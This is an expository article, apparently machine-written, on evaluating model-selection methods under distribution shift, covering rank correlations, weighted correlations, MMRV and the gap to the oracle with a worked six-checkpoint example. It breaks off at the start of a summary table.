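# How methods for choosing models under distribution shift are evaluated: rank correlation, gap to oracle and statistical significance

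## What a model selector is and what it is judged against

A model selector is a rule that scores several trained machine-learning models and picks the one with the best score. There are usually several to choose from, because a long training run saves copies of the model at different moments, called checkpoints, and engineers usually repeat the run with other settings, random seeds or architectures. If the model will be used on data like its training data, engineers can simply hold back some labelled examples, measure every model's accuracy on them and pick the most accurate. This procedure fails under distribution shift, when the data the model will be used on differs from its training data. For example, a classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays may be used at another hospital with different machines and patients, where nobody has labelled any X-rays yet. The distribution of the training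 data is called the source, and the shifted distribution on which the model will be used is called the target.

To evaluate a selector, researchers take a labeled target, hide the labels from the selector, and then compare its scores with the models' actual accuracies on that target.

### Models that tie on the source

In the usual case, as *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) describes it, several checkpoints, architectures or training runs perform about equally well on source data, and one of them has to be deployed on a shifted target without target labels. Such near-ties are common. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) saved 51 checkpoints in each of 540 training runs on three image benchmarks. In 391 of the runs, more than one checkpoint came within half a percentage point of the run's best accuracy on held-out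 source data. Where at least three checkpoints were that close, source accuracy barely predicted their order on the target. The average rank correlation (from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no agreement in order) was between −0.045 and 0.138, depending on the benchmark.

Choosing the wrong model can substantially reduce performance. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares the checkpoints with the best source accuracy and the best target accuracy within each training run of 10,000 steps. One of its models scored 1.03 percentage points below ordinary training with the checkpoint chosen by source accuracy, and 2.80 points above it with the checkpoint chosen by target accuracy. At one level of training complexity, selecting by source accuracy recovered about 53% of the available gain in one shift setting and 26% in another.

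### Notation

The candidate set contains n models, numbered 1 to n. Candidate i has a selector score s_i and a target accuracy a_i, the share of labelled target examples that it classifies correctly. The selector picks the candidate with the highest s_i. The oracle is the candidate with the highest a_i, and only an evaluator with target labels can identify it.

This report treats higher scores as better, so published scores for which lower is better, such as TopoGeoScore's measure of checkpoint robustness, need a change of sign. A selector also needs a rule for ties. For example, the source-accuracy selector of Liu and colleagues takes the earliest checkpoint among those with the top score.

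*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the same definition in terms of loss. Ideally one would minimize the expected target loss over all possible models, but nobody can search that space, so one minimizes it over a finite set of candidates. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the minimizer is the candidate with the highest target accuracy. The oracle is only the best model in that set, so adding a stronger candidate changes the oracle even though the selector's rule stays the same.

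### What a selector may use

Selectors differ in the information they may draw on, and four levels cover most of the literature.

The most restricted selectors use labelled source data and nothing from the target. Source accuracy is the simplest. TopoGeoScore is more elaborate and scores the geometry of a model's internal representation of source examples. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows source labels and rules out anything measured on the shifted data.

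At the next level, the selector may also use unlabelled target inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which estimates target accuracy from the model's confidence. If a model gets 80% of held-out source examples right, ATC finds the confidence threshold that 80% of those examples exceed. If 65% of target inputs exceed the same threshold, it estimates target accuracy at 65%. Deep Embedded Validation (You et al.) instead reweights the source errors. It multiplies each source example's loss by q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of source and target inputs. On average, the weighted loss equals the target loss, provided that the correct labels for a given input have not changed and that the source covers every region where target inputs occur. The method estimates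 this ratio on the model's learned features by training a small classifier to tell source from target examples. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) also works at this level, ranking chest X-ray models for a new institution from its unlabelled images.

A third approach uses a few target labels. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement and disagreement among the candidate models to choose which target examples a person should label next. As labels come in, it updates the probability that each candidate is the best one. On the paper's 26 benchmark tasks, this reduced the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method.

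With full target labels, one can identify the oracle directly. This gives a reference point for evaluation, but a practitioner cannot select models this way.

Some procedures don't fit neatly into these levels because they use labels from a third distribution. According to You et al., the organizers of the VisDA adaptation challenge released a labelled validation set that differed from both source and target. This is fair if everyone has the set, but the third distribution may not resemble the target.

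### DomainBed's three rules

Researchers began to dispute the levels openly in domain generalization, where a model trains on several labelled domains (photographs and cartoons, say) and must then work on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that an algorithm without a rule for selecting its models is incomplete, and introduced DomainBed, a testbed with three such rules.

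- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back part of every training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the target resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.** For each setting of the hyperparameters, train one model per training domain with that domain left out, and test it on the omitted domain. Choose the setting with the best average and retrain on all the domains. The assumption here is that training and target domains are draws from one common distribution over domains.
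- **Test-domain validation.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the target itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle rule and do not regard it as a valid way to benchmark.

Ordinary training, which the field calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), averaged 67.0% target accuracy over seven datasets with the first rule, 63.8% with the second and 68.9% with the third. DomainBed's third rule differs from the oracle defined above because it allowed only 20 queries per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting, and considered only the final checkpoint of each run. On the Office-Home dataset, it scored slightly below training-domain validation for ERM (67.1% against 67.5%, within the error bars). The oracle cannot score below another rule that chooses from the same set, because it picks the candidate with the highest a_i.

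The same experiments show that comparing algorithms can mislead when their models were selected with different levels of information. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is an algorithm that looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain. It averaged 66.0% with training-domain validation, one point below ERM, and 69.2% with test-domain validation, 0.3 points above ERM. Comparing IRM under test-domain validation with ERM under training-domain validation would give IRM an advantage of 2.2 points, which neither like-for-like comparison supports. Most of IRM's improvement came from a single dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. IRM's accuracy there rose from 51.8% to 70.2% when target labels were used to select the model.

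Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) note in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* that many papers report methods tuned on target test labels, and they blame this habit for over-optimism about progress. In their own benchmark of six adaptation algorithms over 21 shifts, models chosen by the oracle averaged 69.87%, while the best of 15 usable selectors, which they call validators, reached 66.29%.

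The warning applies to selectors as much as to training algorithms. If a selector that uses unlabelled target images beats one that uses only source data, part of the margin may come from having the images. That contribution can be well worth measuring, but anyone reporting the comparison has to state which data each selector used.

### Ranking models and predicting across datasets

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks that have similar names and use the same statistics. One is to predict how accurate a single model will be on each of many target datasets. The other is model selection, which means ranking many models on a single target dataset.

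A score can predict one model's accuracy well across datasets and still rank different models badly. Deng and colleagues tested a score called average energy, which is computed from a model's raw outputs before they are converted into probabilities. For one network, DenseNet, a straight line in this score accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy across corrupted versions of the ImageNet test set (R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect fit). Across a large pool of models on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the rank correlation between average energy and accuracy was −0.230. The two results use different datasets, so this is not a controlled comparison, but differences between models can produce such a reversal. If a score equals a model's target accuracy plus a constant that differs from model to model, it tracks accuracy perfectly for any one model across datasets, yet the constants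 can put many models in any order on a single dataset. A constant of roughly this kind is plausible for average energy because the scale of raw outputs varies with architecture and training recipe.

Good accuracy predictions are therefore weak evidence that a method chooses well between models. In their main experiments, Garg and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the target data, and found that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This result is relevant to monitoring a deployed model, but it doesn't show whether ATC picks the right model from a set, which needs a separate test.

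### Target accuracy and the drop in accuracy

Evaluators also disagree about the quantity the scores should match. Most use target accuracy. Others use the drop, source accuracy minus target accuracy, because they consider a model robust if it loses little accuracy. If b_i is candidate i's source accuracy, the drop is b_i − a_i. The model with the smallest drop is guaranteed to have the highest a_i only if all the b_i are equal.

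In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues selected checkpoints on OfficeHome using only expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In 94.4% of runs, the selected checkpoint was step 0, before any training on the task. An untrained classifier has low confidence and low accuracy, so the two match fairly well. The selected checkpoints averaged 2.96% accuracy on the source and 2.55% on the target, a drop of 0.41 points. Selecting by source accuracy gave 76.14% and 60.87%, a drop of 15.27 points. Judging the two methods by the drop alone would therefore favor ECE, even though the checkpoints it selected were useless.

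Nakai and colleagues rank models by a version of the drop, training accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted images, and they warn that minimizing it can favour a model that is worse on both. Their main analysis reduces this risk by keeping only models with a very low training loss, whose training accuracies can hardly differ. When candidates tie on source accuracy, the drop and target accuracy rank them in the same order. In a mixed set of early and late checkpoints the two rankings may differ, and then a practitioner can learn little from a selector's good record on the drop about which model will make the fewest mistakes. From here on, a_i denotes target accuracy.

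### Why no selector can come with a guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that no selector using only source data can always find the best model if the target distribution can be anything.

The proof needs two checkpoints that disagree on one input, such as an image x that the first labels "cat" and the second labels "dog". Two possible targets each contain only x. In one, the correct label is "cat", so the first checkpoint scores 100% and the second scores zero. In the other, the correct label is "dog", and the scores are reversed. The source data and the saved checkpoints are the same in both cases, so a source-only selector must make the same choice for both targets. No checkpoint is right on both, so that choice is wrong on at least one. If the selector randomizes, its probabilities of choosing correctly on the two targets add up to at most 1, so on at least one of them it succeeds no more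 than half the time.

The construction also applies to selectors that use unlabelled target data, because both targets contain the same image. Garg and colleagues prove the general version for accuracy estimation: even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, one can determine an arbitrary model's target accuracy only with further assumptions that specify how labels depend on inputs in the target. It is enough to assume that this dependence has not changed, or that only the class frequencies have changed. But the same target inputs can be compatible with both assumptions, which then imply different error rates, so a method that is right under one is wrong under the other. In the cat-and-dog case, a single target label would be enough to tell the two targets apart.

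The theorem does not rule out selectors that work on the shifts found in practice, where targets are not single images with adversarial labels. Liu and colleagues also give a condition under which the ranking of checkpoints on the source carries over to the target. Target accuracy can be written as an increasing function of source accuracy plus a remainder specific to each checkpoint. A checkpoint that leads on the source then also leads on the target whenever the gain in target accuracy predicted by the function exceeds the largest difference between remainders. Large leads may meet this condition, but near-ties, where a selector is most needed, generally will not. Checking the condition requires target labels.

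The only way to find out whether a selector works is to run it on candidates whose target accuracies have been measured. Success on one shift does not guarantee success on another. When Deng and colleagues ranked models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, ATC's rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.992 on a re-collected version of the test set and 0.220 on a version with heavy noise.

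### A running example

We compare the measures of agreement using six checkpoints, A to F. Their target accuracies range from 50% to 70%, and we treat these as exact for now. Two selectors, P and Q, score the checkpoints. The table shows how each selector ranks them, from 1 for the worst score to 6 for the best.

| Checkpoint | Target accuracy | Place by P | Place by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 5 |
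| B | 58% | 2 | 4 |
| C | 63% | 6 | 3 |
| D | 66% | 3 | 2 |
| E | 68% | 4 | 1 |
| F | 70% | 5 | 6 |

From worst to best, P ranks the checkpoints A B D E F C. This is the true order except that C is at the top, so P selects C for deployment. Q ranks them E D C B A F. This reverses the true order of A through E but keeps F at the top, so Q selects F, the oracle.

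## Measures of rank agreement with target accuracy

Most published evaluations report a correlation between the scores s_i and the target accuracies a_i over the whole candidate set, so they would rate selector P above selector Q even though Q picks the oracle. Evaluations use several correlation measures, which can lead to different conclusions about the same selector.

### Pearson's r and R²

Pearson's correlation uses the scores and accuracies as they stand:

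r = Σ(s_i − s̄)(a_i − ā) / √( Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(a_i − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are the averages over all candidates. The value is 1 if the points (s_i, a_i) lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. R², the coefficient of determination, is the share of the variation in accuracy that the best-fitting straight line accounts for. With a single score, it equals r squared.

A high R² helps in converting scores into estimates of accuracy, but selecting a model requires only the right order, and R² can understate or overstate how well the scores order the models. It understates this when accuracy rises with the score along a curve, because the highest score still identifies the best model even though no straight line fits well.

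R² overstates rank agreement when one extreme model dominates the sums used to compute it. Suppose one checkpoint has collapsed to 10% accuracy while five others reach 66%, 67%, 68%, 69% and 70%, and a selector scores the six at 10, 70, 69, 68, 67 and 66, respectively. R² is 0.986, almost entirely because the collapsed checkpoint is far from the rest on both axes. Yet the selector ranks the five usable checkpoints in exactly the reverse order and picks the one with 66% accuracy.

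Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, ran into both problems, and a third, in a benchmark of ten label-free scores on 29 shifted datasets, with 1,444 trained models. They illustrate their case against R² with three plots:

- MaNo, a score based on the overall size of a model's outputs, had an R² of 0.912 on the "Real" images of OfficeHome. The rank correlation was only 0.475. A few models with less than 40% accuracy were responsible for the good fit.
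- Meta-Distribution Energy (MDE) had an R² of 0.881 on the art images of PACS, but a rank correlation of −0.911. The score was closely related to accuracy in the wrong direction, which R² cannot reveal because squaring removes the sign.
- Dispersion, which measures how far apart a model's groups of features lie, had an R² of only 0.475 on OfficeHome's product images. The rank correlation was 0.793, since accuracy rose fairly steadily with the score, though not along a line.

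For these reasons, they made Spearman's rank correlation their main measure.

### Spearman's ρ

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. The evaluator replaces each score by its place among the scores and each accuracy by its place among the accuracies. If there are no ties and d_i is the difference between candidate i's two places, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / ( n(n² − 1) )

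For the running example, the differences are:

| Checkpoint | True place | Place by P | d for P | d² for P | Place by Q | d for Q | d² for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 16 |
| F | 6 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 12 | | | 40 |

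With n = 6, the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210. P therefore has ρ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.657, and Q has ρ = 1 − 240/210 = −0.143.

Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as taking logarithms, changes neither ρ nor the selector's choice, so ρ suits the task better than r does. A single outlier also has limited influence on ρ, because its rank can be off by at most n − 1 places. In the example with the collapsed checkpoint, ρ is −0.143, whereas R² was 0.986.

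Q has the same ρ, although it ranks only the best checkpoint correctly and the other selector ranks only the worst correctly. Selecting by Q therefore gives the oracle checkpoint, while selecting by the other gives the worst of the usable models. ρ does not distinguish these cases because an error of three places adds 9 to the sum of squared rank differences wherever in the ranking it occurs.

A whole group of bad models can also inflate a rank correlation. Suppose ten of 20 candidates have failed, and a selector ranks all ten below the others but orders each half at random. Its ρ averages 0.75. Yu and colleagues call a score effective on a dataset if its ρ exceeds 0.7, so this selector would usually pass even though its ranking gives no information about which of the ten good models is best.

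The mix of candidate models matters as much as the formula. Yu and colleagues point out that some earlier papers computed correlations only among models of one architecture, where most values exceeded 0.95. They mixed architectures instead, as a practitioner choosing from a pool of downloaded models would. Nine of the ten scores still had correlations above 0.7 on CIFAR-10 images with synthetic corruptions, but none did on iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

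### Kendall's τ and ties

Kendall's τ is based on pairs of candidates. A pair is concordant if the scores and the accuracies put its two members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among the n(n − 1)/2 pairs in total,

τ-a = (C − D) / ( n(n − 1)/2 )

Six checkpoints form 15 pairs. P misorders three pairs (C and D, C and E, and C and F), so τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Q misorders all ten pairs among A to E and correctly orders the five pairs that include F, so τ = (5 − 10)/15 = −0.33.

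Kendall's τ is easier to interpret than ρ because, if there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the probability that the selector correctly orders two candidates drawn at random. This probability is 80% for P and 33% for Q.

Because ρ squares rank differences, it penalises one large displacement more than several small ones, whereas τ counts only discordant pairs. A selector with the order B A D C F E, from worst to best, swaps three pairs of neighbours. Like P, it has three discordant pairs and a τ of 0.60. But its squared rank differences add up to only 6, so its ρ is 0.829, compared with 0.657 for P. Neither measure reflects that this selector deploys E, the second-best checkpoint, while P deploys C, the fourth-best.

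Ties need a convention. They are common when a selector gives only coarse scores or when the evaluator has few test cases. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, for example, tested checkpoints of robot-control policies in 30 real trials each, so only 31 success rates were possible. In τ-a, a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. The variant τ-b also reduces the denominator:

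τ-b = (C − D) / √( (N − T_s)(N − T_a) )

N is the total number of pairs, T_s the number tied on score and T_a the number tied on accuracy.

Suppose a selector gives A, B and C one low score and D, E and F one high score. It orders nine pairs correctly and ties the other six, so τ-a is 9/15 = 0.60, the same as for P, while τ-b is 9/√(9 × 15) = 0.77. The higher value reflects that the selector never contradicts the true order. But the selector also leaves the choice between D, E and F to the tie-breaking rule, which is a weakness and an argument for τ-a. An evaluation that reports only "Kendall's τ" doesn't specify which version it used, and the choice can change the result by this much.

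To compute ρ, evaluators usually give tied candidates the average of the ranks they share, as Kim and colleagues do. The evaluator should then compute Pearson's correlation on those ranks, because ties make the shortcut formula based on squared rank differences inexact. In the example just given, the shortcut yields 0.886 and the correct value is 0.878. If every candidate has the same score, τ-a is zero, and ρ and τ-b are undefined because their denominators are zero.

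### When a lower score means a better model

Losses, calibration errors and distances normally fall as models improve, so a good selector based on them correlates negatively with accuracy unless its sign is reversed. Kim and colleagues reverse the sign of all their baselines.

MDE illustrates how much a score's direction can matter. In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, MDE's ρ is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets, and the averages include these negative values unchanged. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MDE has ρ = −0.832, and the average ρ across the ten scores is 0.746. Reversing MDE's sign would raise the average to 0.912, and all ten scores would pass the 0.7 threshold instead of nine.

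Reversing a score is legitimate if the evaluator decides to do so before seeing the results. Choosing the direction that fits the results amounts to using target labels, and so does reporting the absolute value of ρ, though less visibly. No single direction would have worked for MDE on all 29 datasets. Its ρ was 0.496 on CivilComments, a set of online comments, and 0.535 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, so a reversed MDE would have ranked models poorly on both. Nakai and colleagues fixed the direction of every selector before looking at the shifted data.

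The sign of the correlation also depends on what the measure is correlated with. Nakai and colleagues use the drop in accuracy, so a positive correlation means that larger values go with larger drops. A measure with a positive correlation is then useful for selection when one picks the model with the smallest value.

### Giving the top of the ranking more weight

An evaluator who cares mainly about the model to be deployed can use a rank correlation that weights the candidates. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, used a weighted Spearman correlation to compare selectors, which they call validators. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a model trains on both labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

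The argument for the weights uses a hypothetical set of checkpoints that a validator ranks perfectly, except that the checkpoint with the highest score has 0% accuracy. With 1,000 checkpoints, Spearman's ρ would be 0.994, yet anyone who used the validator to choose a checkpoint would deploy a useless model.

Their weight for candidate i is

w_i = max( rank(s_i)/R_s , rank(a_i)/R_a )²

The worst candidate has rank 1, and R_s and R_a are the highest ranks among the scores and the accuracies, respectively. A candidate gets a large weight if either its score or its accuracy is high, because a bad model with a high score may be deployed by mistake and a good model with a low score may be missed.

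Each candidate's weighted rank is its own weight plus the weights of all candidates below it, with an adjustment for ties. The weighted correlation is Pearson's formula applied to these ranks, with every term and both means weighted by w_i.

For P, the weights of A to F are 1, 4, 36, 16, 25 and 36, each divided by 36. C has the maximum weight because P gives it the highest score. Leaving out the common divisor, C's weighted place is 41 by accuracy and 118 by score. P's error on C roughly cancels its agreement with accuracy on the other candidates, so its weighted correlation is −0.04, compared with an ordinary ρ of 0.657. Q's correlation rises from −0.143 to 0.38, above P's, because Q ranks F correctly and F is the only candidate with maximum weight for Q.

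Musgrave and colleagues found similar differences on real checkpoints. One validator clusters the target features and measures how well separated the clusters are. On the shift from art to real images in OfficeHome, its ordinary ρ was 0.585, but its weighted ρ was 0.000 because the checkpoints with the highest scores had the lowest accuracies. On the reverse shift, a validator based on the model's confidence had an ordinary ρ of 0.845 and a weighted ρ of 0.247. Checkpoints with accuracies anywhere between 40% and 70% received nearly the same score.

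Musgrave and colleagues decided against using only the top few models for their general ranking of validators because it is less stable. When they added random noise to the accuracies, the ranking changed little under the weighted correlation, but it changed considerably when they ranked validators by the average accuracy of the top N training runs, even with N = 100.

Yu and colleagues suggest also reporting a correlation among the top models. Their ρ@10% is the rank correlation within the highest-scoring tenth of models, or within the top ten if there are fewer than 100 models. For MaNo on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult images on which most models do badly, they report an overall ρ of 0.417 and a ρ@10% of 0.927. ATC shows the opposite pattern on part of NICO++, a dataset with varying backgrounds, with 0.952 overall and 0.455 among the top ten models. These top groups contain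 only about ten models each, so their correlations are rough.

### The validator benchmark of 2022

Musgrave and colleagues applied the weighted correlation to a million checkpoints. They trained ten adaptation algorithms on each of 31 shifts between image domains, with 100 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm and 20 saved checkpoints per run. They repeated the search for 19 of the shifts with features from a second layer. They compared 35 variants of eight kinds of validator.

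No validator was best across all datasets and algorithms. The simplest one, accuracy on held-out source data, had the highest average weighted correlation on Office31 and OfficeHome, and also for six of the ten algorithms. BNM had the highest on the digit images of MNIST and on DomainNet126, where source accuracy did poorly. It computes the nuclear norm of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which is large when predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. ClassAMI, which groups the features into clusters and checks whether the clusters match the predicted classes, was the best validator for three algorithms. Pairing it with those algorithms produced the most accurate models. Soft neighbourhood density, which gives higher scores when features have many close neighbours, was consistently last.

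Musgrave and colleagues could not use correlation to compare combinations of algorithm and validator, because a validator that ranks a poor algorithm's checkpoints perfectly has a high correlation even though every checkpoint is bad. They instead used the average accuracy of the five runs with the highest scores.

Even with the best validator for each algorithm, accuracy was on average 1.7 to 6.3 points lower than with selection by target labels. On DomainNet126, for the six algorithms paired with source accuracy, the selected models were no more accurate than the unadapted model on any of the 12 shifts. In the shift from clipart to paintings, the DANN algorithm could reach 44.6% accuracy with selection by target labels, but selection by source accuracy gave 36.4%, the same as no adaptation. Source accuracy does not measure improvement on the target, so selecting by it can miss checkpoints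 that have improved there.

These results describe the validators available in 2022. In the later benchmark by Ericsson and colleagues, validators still fell short of the oracle. *ODP-Bench* also covers the nuclear norm, the quantity BNM is based on, with less favourable results. The nuclear norm's ρ ranged from 0.934 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to −0.779 on CivilComments. On DomainNet, it was 0.563, compared with 0.841 for ATC. This is only indirect evidence about the earlier ranking, because *ODP-Bench* used ordinary ρ and models that had not trained on target images. But it suggests that BNM's lead on DomainNet126 depended on which validators it was compared with.

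### Comparing models that differ in one hyperparameter

A correlation over a varied set of candidate models may mostly reflect large, obvious differences in accuracy. Suppose one architecture reaches 50%, 52% and 54% accuracy with three settings of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and another reaches 64%, 66% and 68%. A selector that ranks every model of the better architecture above every model of the worse one, but reverses the order within each, has ρ = 0.54. For an engineer who has already chosen an architecture, this selector gets every remaining comparison wrong.

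The granulated Kendall score, which Jiang and colleagues used in a 2020 benchmark of 40 measures of generalization, addresses this problem. Nakai and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Divide the trained models into groups in which exactly one hyperparameter varies and all others are fixed.
2. Compute τ-a between the measure and the drop in accuracy within each group.
3. Average these values over all groups.

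In the example above, with weight decay as the only hyperparameter, the score is −1.

The average gives some hyperparameters more weight than others because every group counts equally. In a full grid of two learning rates and four weight decays, the learning rate varies in four groups and weight decay varies in two. The learning rate therefore contributes two thirds of the average, even though each of its groups contains only two models.

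The score can also differ greatly between architectures. For measures of calibration and confidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the summarized score was 0.355 for Network in Network (NiN), but only 0.044 for a simple convolutional network and 0.092 for a ResNet.

Since an average can conceal bad failures, Nakai and colleagues add the sign-error rate, following work by Dziugaite and colleagues from 2020. They take two configurations that differ in one hyperparameter, such as a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.01, and call this pair an environment. Each configuration has several runs with different random seeds. For every pair made up of one run from each configuration, the error is

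ℓ_ij = ( 1 − sign(μ_i − μ_j) · sign(g_i − g_j) ) / 2

Here μ is the value of the measure and g the drop in accuracy. The error is 0 if the measure orders the two runs correctly, 1 if it reverses them and ½ if there is a tie. If each configuration has three runs and the measure gets six of the nine pairs right, the environment's sign-error rate is one third. Guessing gives one half. (The study can also give less weight to pairs whose difference may be noise.)

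The average error is closely related to τ-a: without weights, it equals (1 − τ-a)/2 over a set of pairs. The study adds to this by reporting the whole distribution of errors over environments, including the mean, the 90th percentile and the maximum. A measure that is always right in nine environments and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of only 0.1, but its maximum error is 1, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing at random.

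For NiN on corrupted images, how reliable the measures were depended strongly on which hyperparameter varied. When the runs differed in learning rate, many measures had average error rates near or above one half, and the rates were much higher in some environments. When the runs differed in weight decay, errors were lower for a wider range of measures, including calibration measures, information criteria and several measures of sharpness (how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly). Nakai and colleagues saw the same broad pattern for NiN on CIFAR-10-P, a dataset of sequences of slightly altered images.

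A good average score is therefore of little help in tuning the learning rate. However, the finding concerns the drop in accuracy, and the study's main evidence for it comes from one small architecture, so it does not establish that comparing models that differ in weight decay is easier in general.

### Weighting a wrong pair by its size

None of the measures so far depends on how many percentage points of accuracy separate two models. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking counts the same whether their accuracies are 69% and 70% or 50% and 70%.

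*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows that similar gains in rank correlation can come with very different gains in accuracy. The paper's selector measures how much of each neuron's range of activity the source data cover. For a vision transformer, the selector's ρ was higher than that of source accuracy by 0.186 on VLCS and 0.193 on TerraIncognita, but the accuracy of the selected checkpoints rose by 0.50 percentage points on VLCS and 2.37 on TerraIncognita.

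Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the size of errors into account. Kim and colleagues adopted it from earlier work on testing robots in simulation, and their accuracy a_i is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. For each candidate, the evaluator finds all the others that the selector orders wrongly relative to it and records the largest difference in accuracy among them, or zero if there are none. MMRV is the average of these differences:

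MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j { |a_i − a_j| if the scores and accuracies order i and j differently, otherwise 0 }

Lower values of MMRV are better. P ranks C above D, E and F, which are 3, 5 and 7 points more accurate. The largest errors for A to F are therefore 0, 0, 7, 3, 5 and 7 points, and MMRV is 22/6 = 3.7 points. For Q, the largest errors are 18, 10, 13, 16, 18 and 0 points, which gives an MMRV of 12.5 points. P therefore scores better than Q on MMRV, as it does on ordinary ρ. MMRV penalizes misordering checkpoints with large differences in accuracy anywhere in the ranking, and Q's worst errors involve checkpoints that it would never select for deployment. Only the largest error for each checkpoint counts towards MMRV.

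The formula in *RACE* counts a tie in the scores as an error only for the worse of the two models. A selector that gives all six checkpoints the same score would therefore have an MMRV of 7.5 points, better than Q's, although it provides no information.

Kim and colleagues introduced a selector, also called RACE, that checks a policy's predicted actions against recorded successful attempts and penalizes large deviations, especially early ones. In simulation, they compared it with other selectors on eight tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. With held-out expert demonstrations as the recordings, RACE had an average ρ of 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary validation loss. The difference in MMRV was much smaller, 3.0 against 4.2 points. On a pouring task, RACE did better than the validation loss on ρ (0.797 against 0.766) but worse on MMRV (1.3 against 0.9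 points). The pairs that the validation loss misordered evidently differed less in success.

MMRV is hard to compare between tasks because it depends on how much the candidates' success rates differ. On a can-sorting task, the validation loss ranked the checkpoints almost in reverse (ρ = −0.886), but its MMRV was only 7.3 points. On a box-cleanup task, the mean squared error of the predicted actions had nearly the same ρ, −0.892, but an MMRV of 25.6 points. When a ranking is completely reversed, every checkpoint's largest error is at least half the range between the best and worst success rates, so the MMRV is also at least half that range. The can-sorting checkpoints therefore probably differed by not much more than 15 points, which kept the MMRV low despite the poor ranking.

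## The gap to the oracle and other measures of the chosen model

An engineer who deploys one checkpoint gets that checkpoint's accuracy, however well the selector ranked the others. The most direct way to judge a selector is therefore to measure how much less accurate its chosen checkpoint is than the best one available.

### The gap and the random pick

Let a* be the oracle's target accuracy and a_sel the target accuracy of the candidate that the selector picks. The gap to the oracle, which many papers call regret, is

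gap = a* − a_sel

The gap is zero if the selector picks the oracle and positive if it picks a less accurate model. It describes the simplest decision, in which someone deploys the top-scoring model without first testing it on labelled target data. (Measured accuracies contain some error, which tends to make the oracle look slightly better than it is.)

In the running example, P chooses C, which has an accuracy of 63%, while the oracle F reaches 70%, so P's gap is 7 points. Q chooses F and has a gap of zero, even though its ρ (−0.143) is lower than P's (0.657).

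Whether 7 points is a large loss depends on the other candidates. The six checkpoints have an average accuracy ā of 62.5%, so an engineer who drew one of them at random would have an expected gap of

a* − ā = 70 − 62.5 = 7.5 points

P's gap is thus half a point smaller than the average gap of a random pick, even though P orders 80% of pairs correctly. A gap is hard to interpret without this reference, which the evaluator can compute from the accuracies already measured. A gap of 2 points is good if the average candidate is 15 points below the oracle, but it is the largest possible gap if the worst candidate is only 2 points below.

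The gap also depends on the accuracy of the best candidate. Suppose someone adds a seventh checkpoint with 75% accuracy and P gives it a low score. P still selects C, so the deployed model is the same, but the gap rises from 7 to 12 points. Reporting the selected model's accuracy next to the gap shows whether a change in the gap comes from the selected model or the best candidate.

### Testing a shortlist

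An engineer can often test a few candidates but not all of them. In the robot experiments of Kim and colleagues, testing ten checkpoints took 300 real trials per task, and testing three would have taken 90. A selector is useful in this situation if its highest-scoring candidates include a good one.

Two measures describe this decision. The hit rate at k is the share of candidate sets in which the oracle is among the selector's k highest-scoring candidates. Regret at k is the accuracy lost by someone who tests those k candidates and keeps the best:

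regret at k = a* − (highest a_i among the k candidates with the highest scores)

Regret at k is the ordinary gap when k = 1. P's two highest-scoring checkpoints are C and F. An engineer who tests both will find that F is better and deploy it. P's regret at 2 is therefore zero, even though P barely beats chance at choosing a single model.

Shortlists also need to be compared with random ones, because a longer list is more likely to contain a good model by luck. A random list of k candidates out of n includes the oracle with probability k/n, which is one third for two of the six checkpoints. The expected regret at 2, averaged over the 15 possible pairs, is 3.1 points.

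| Measure | P | Q | Random pick |
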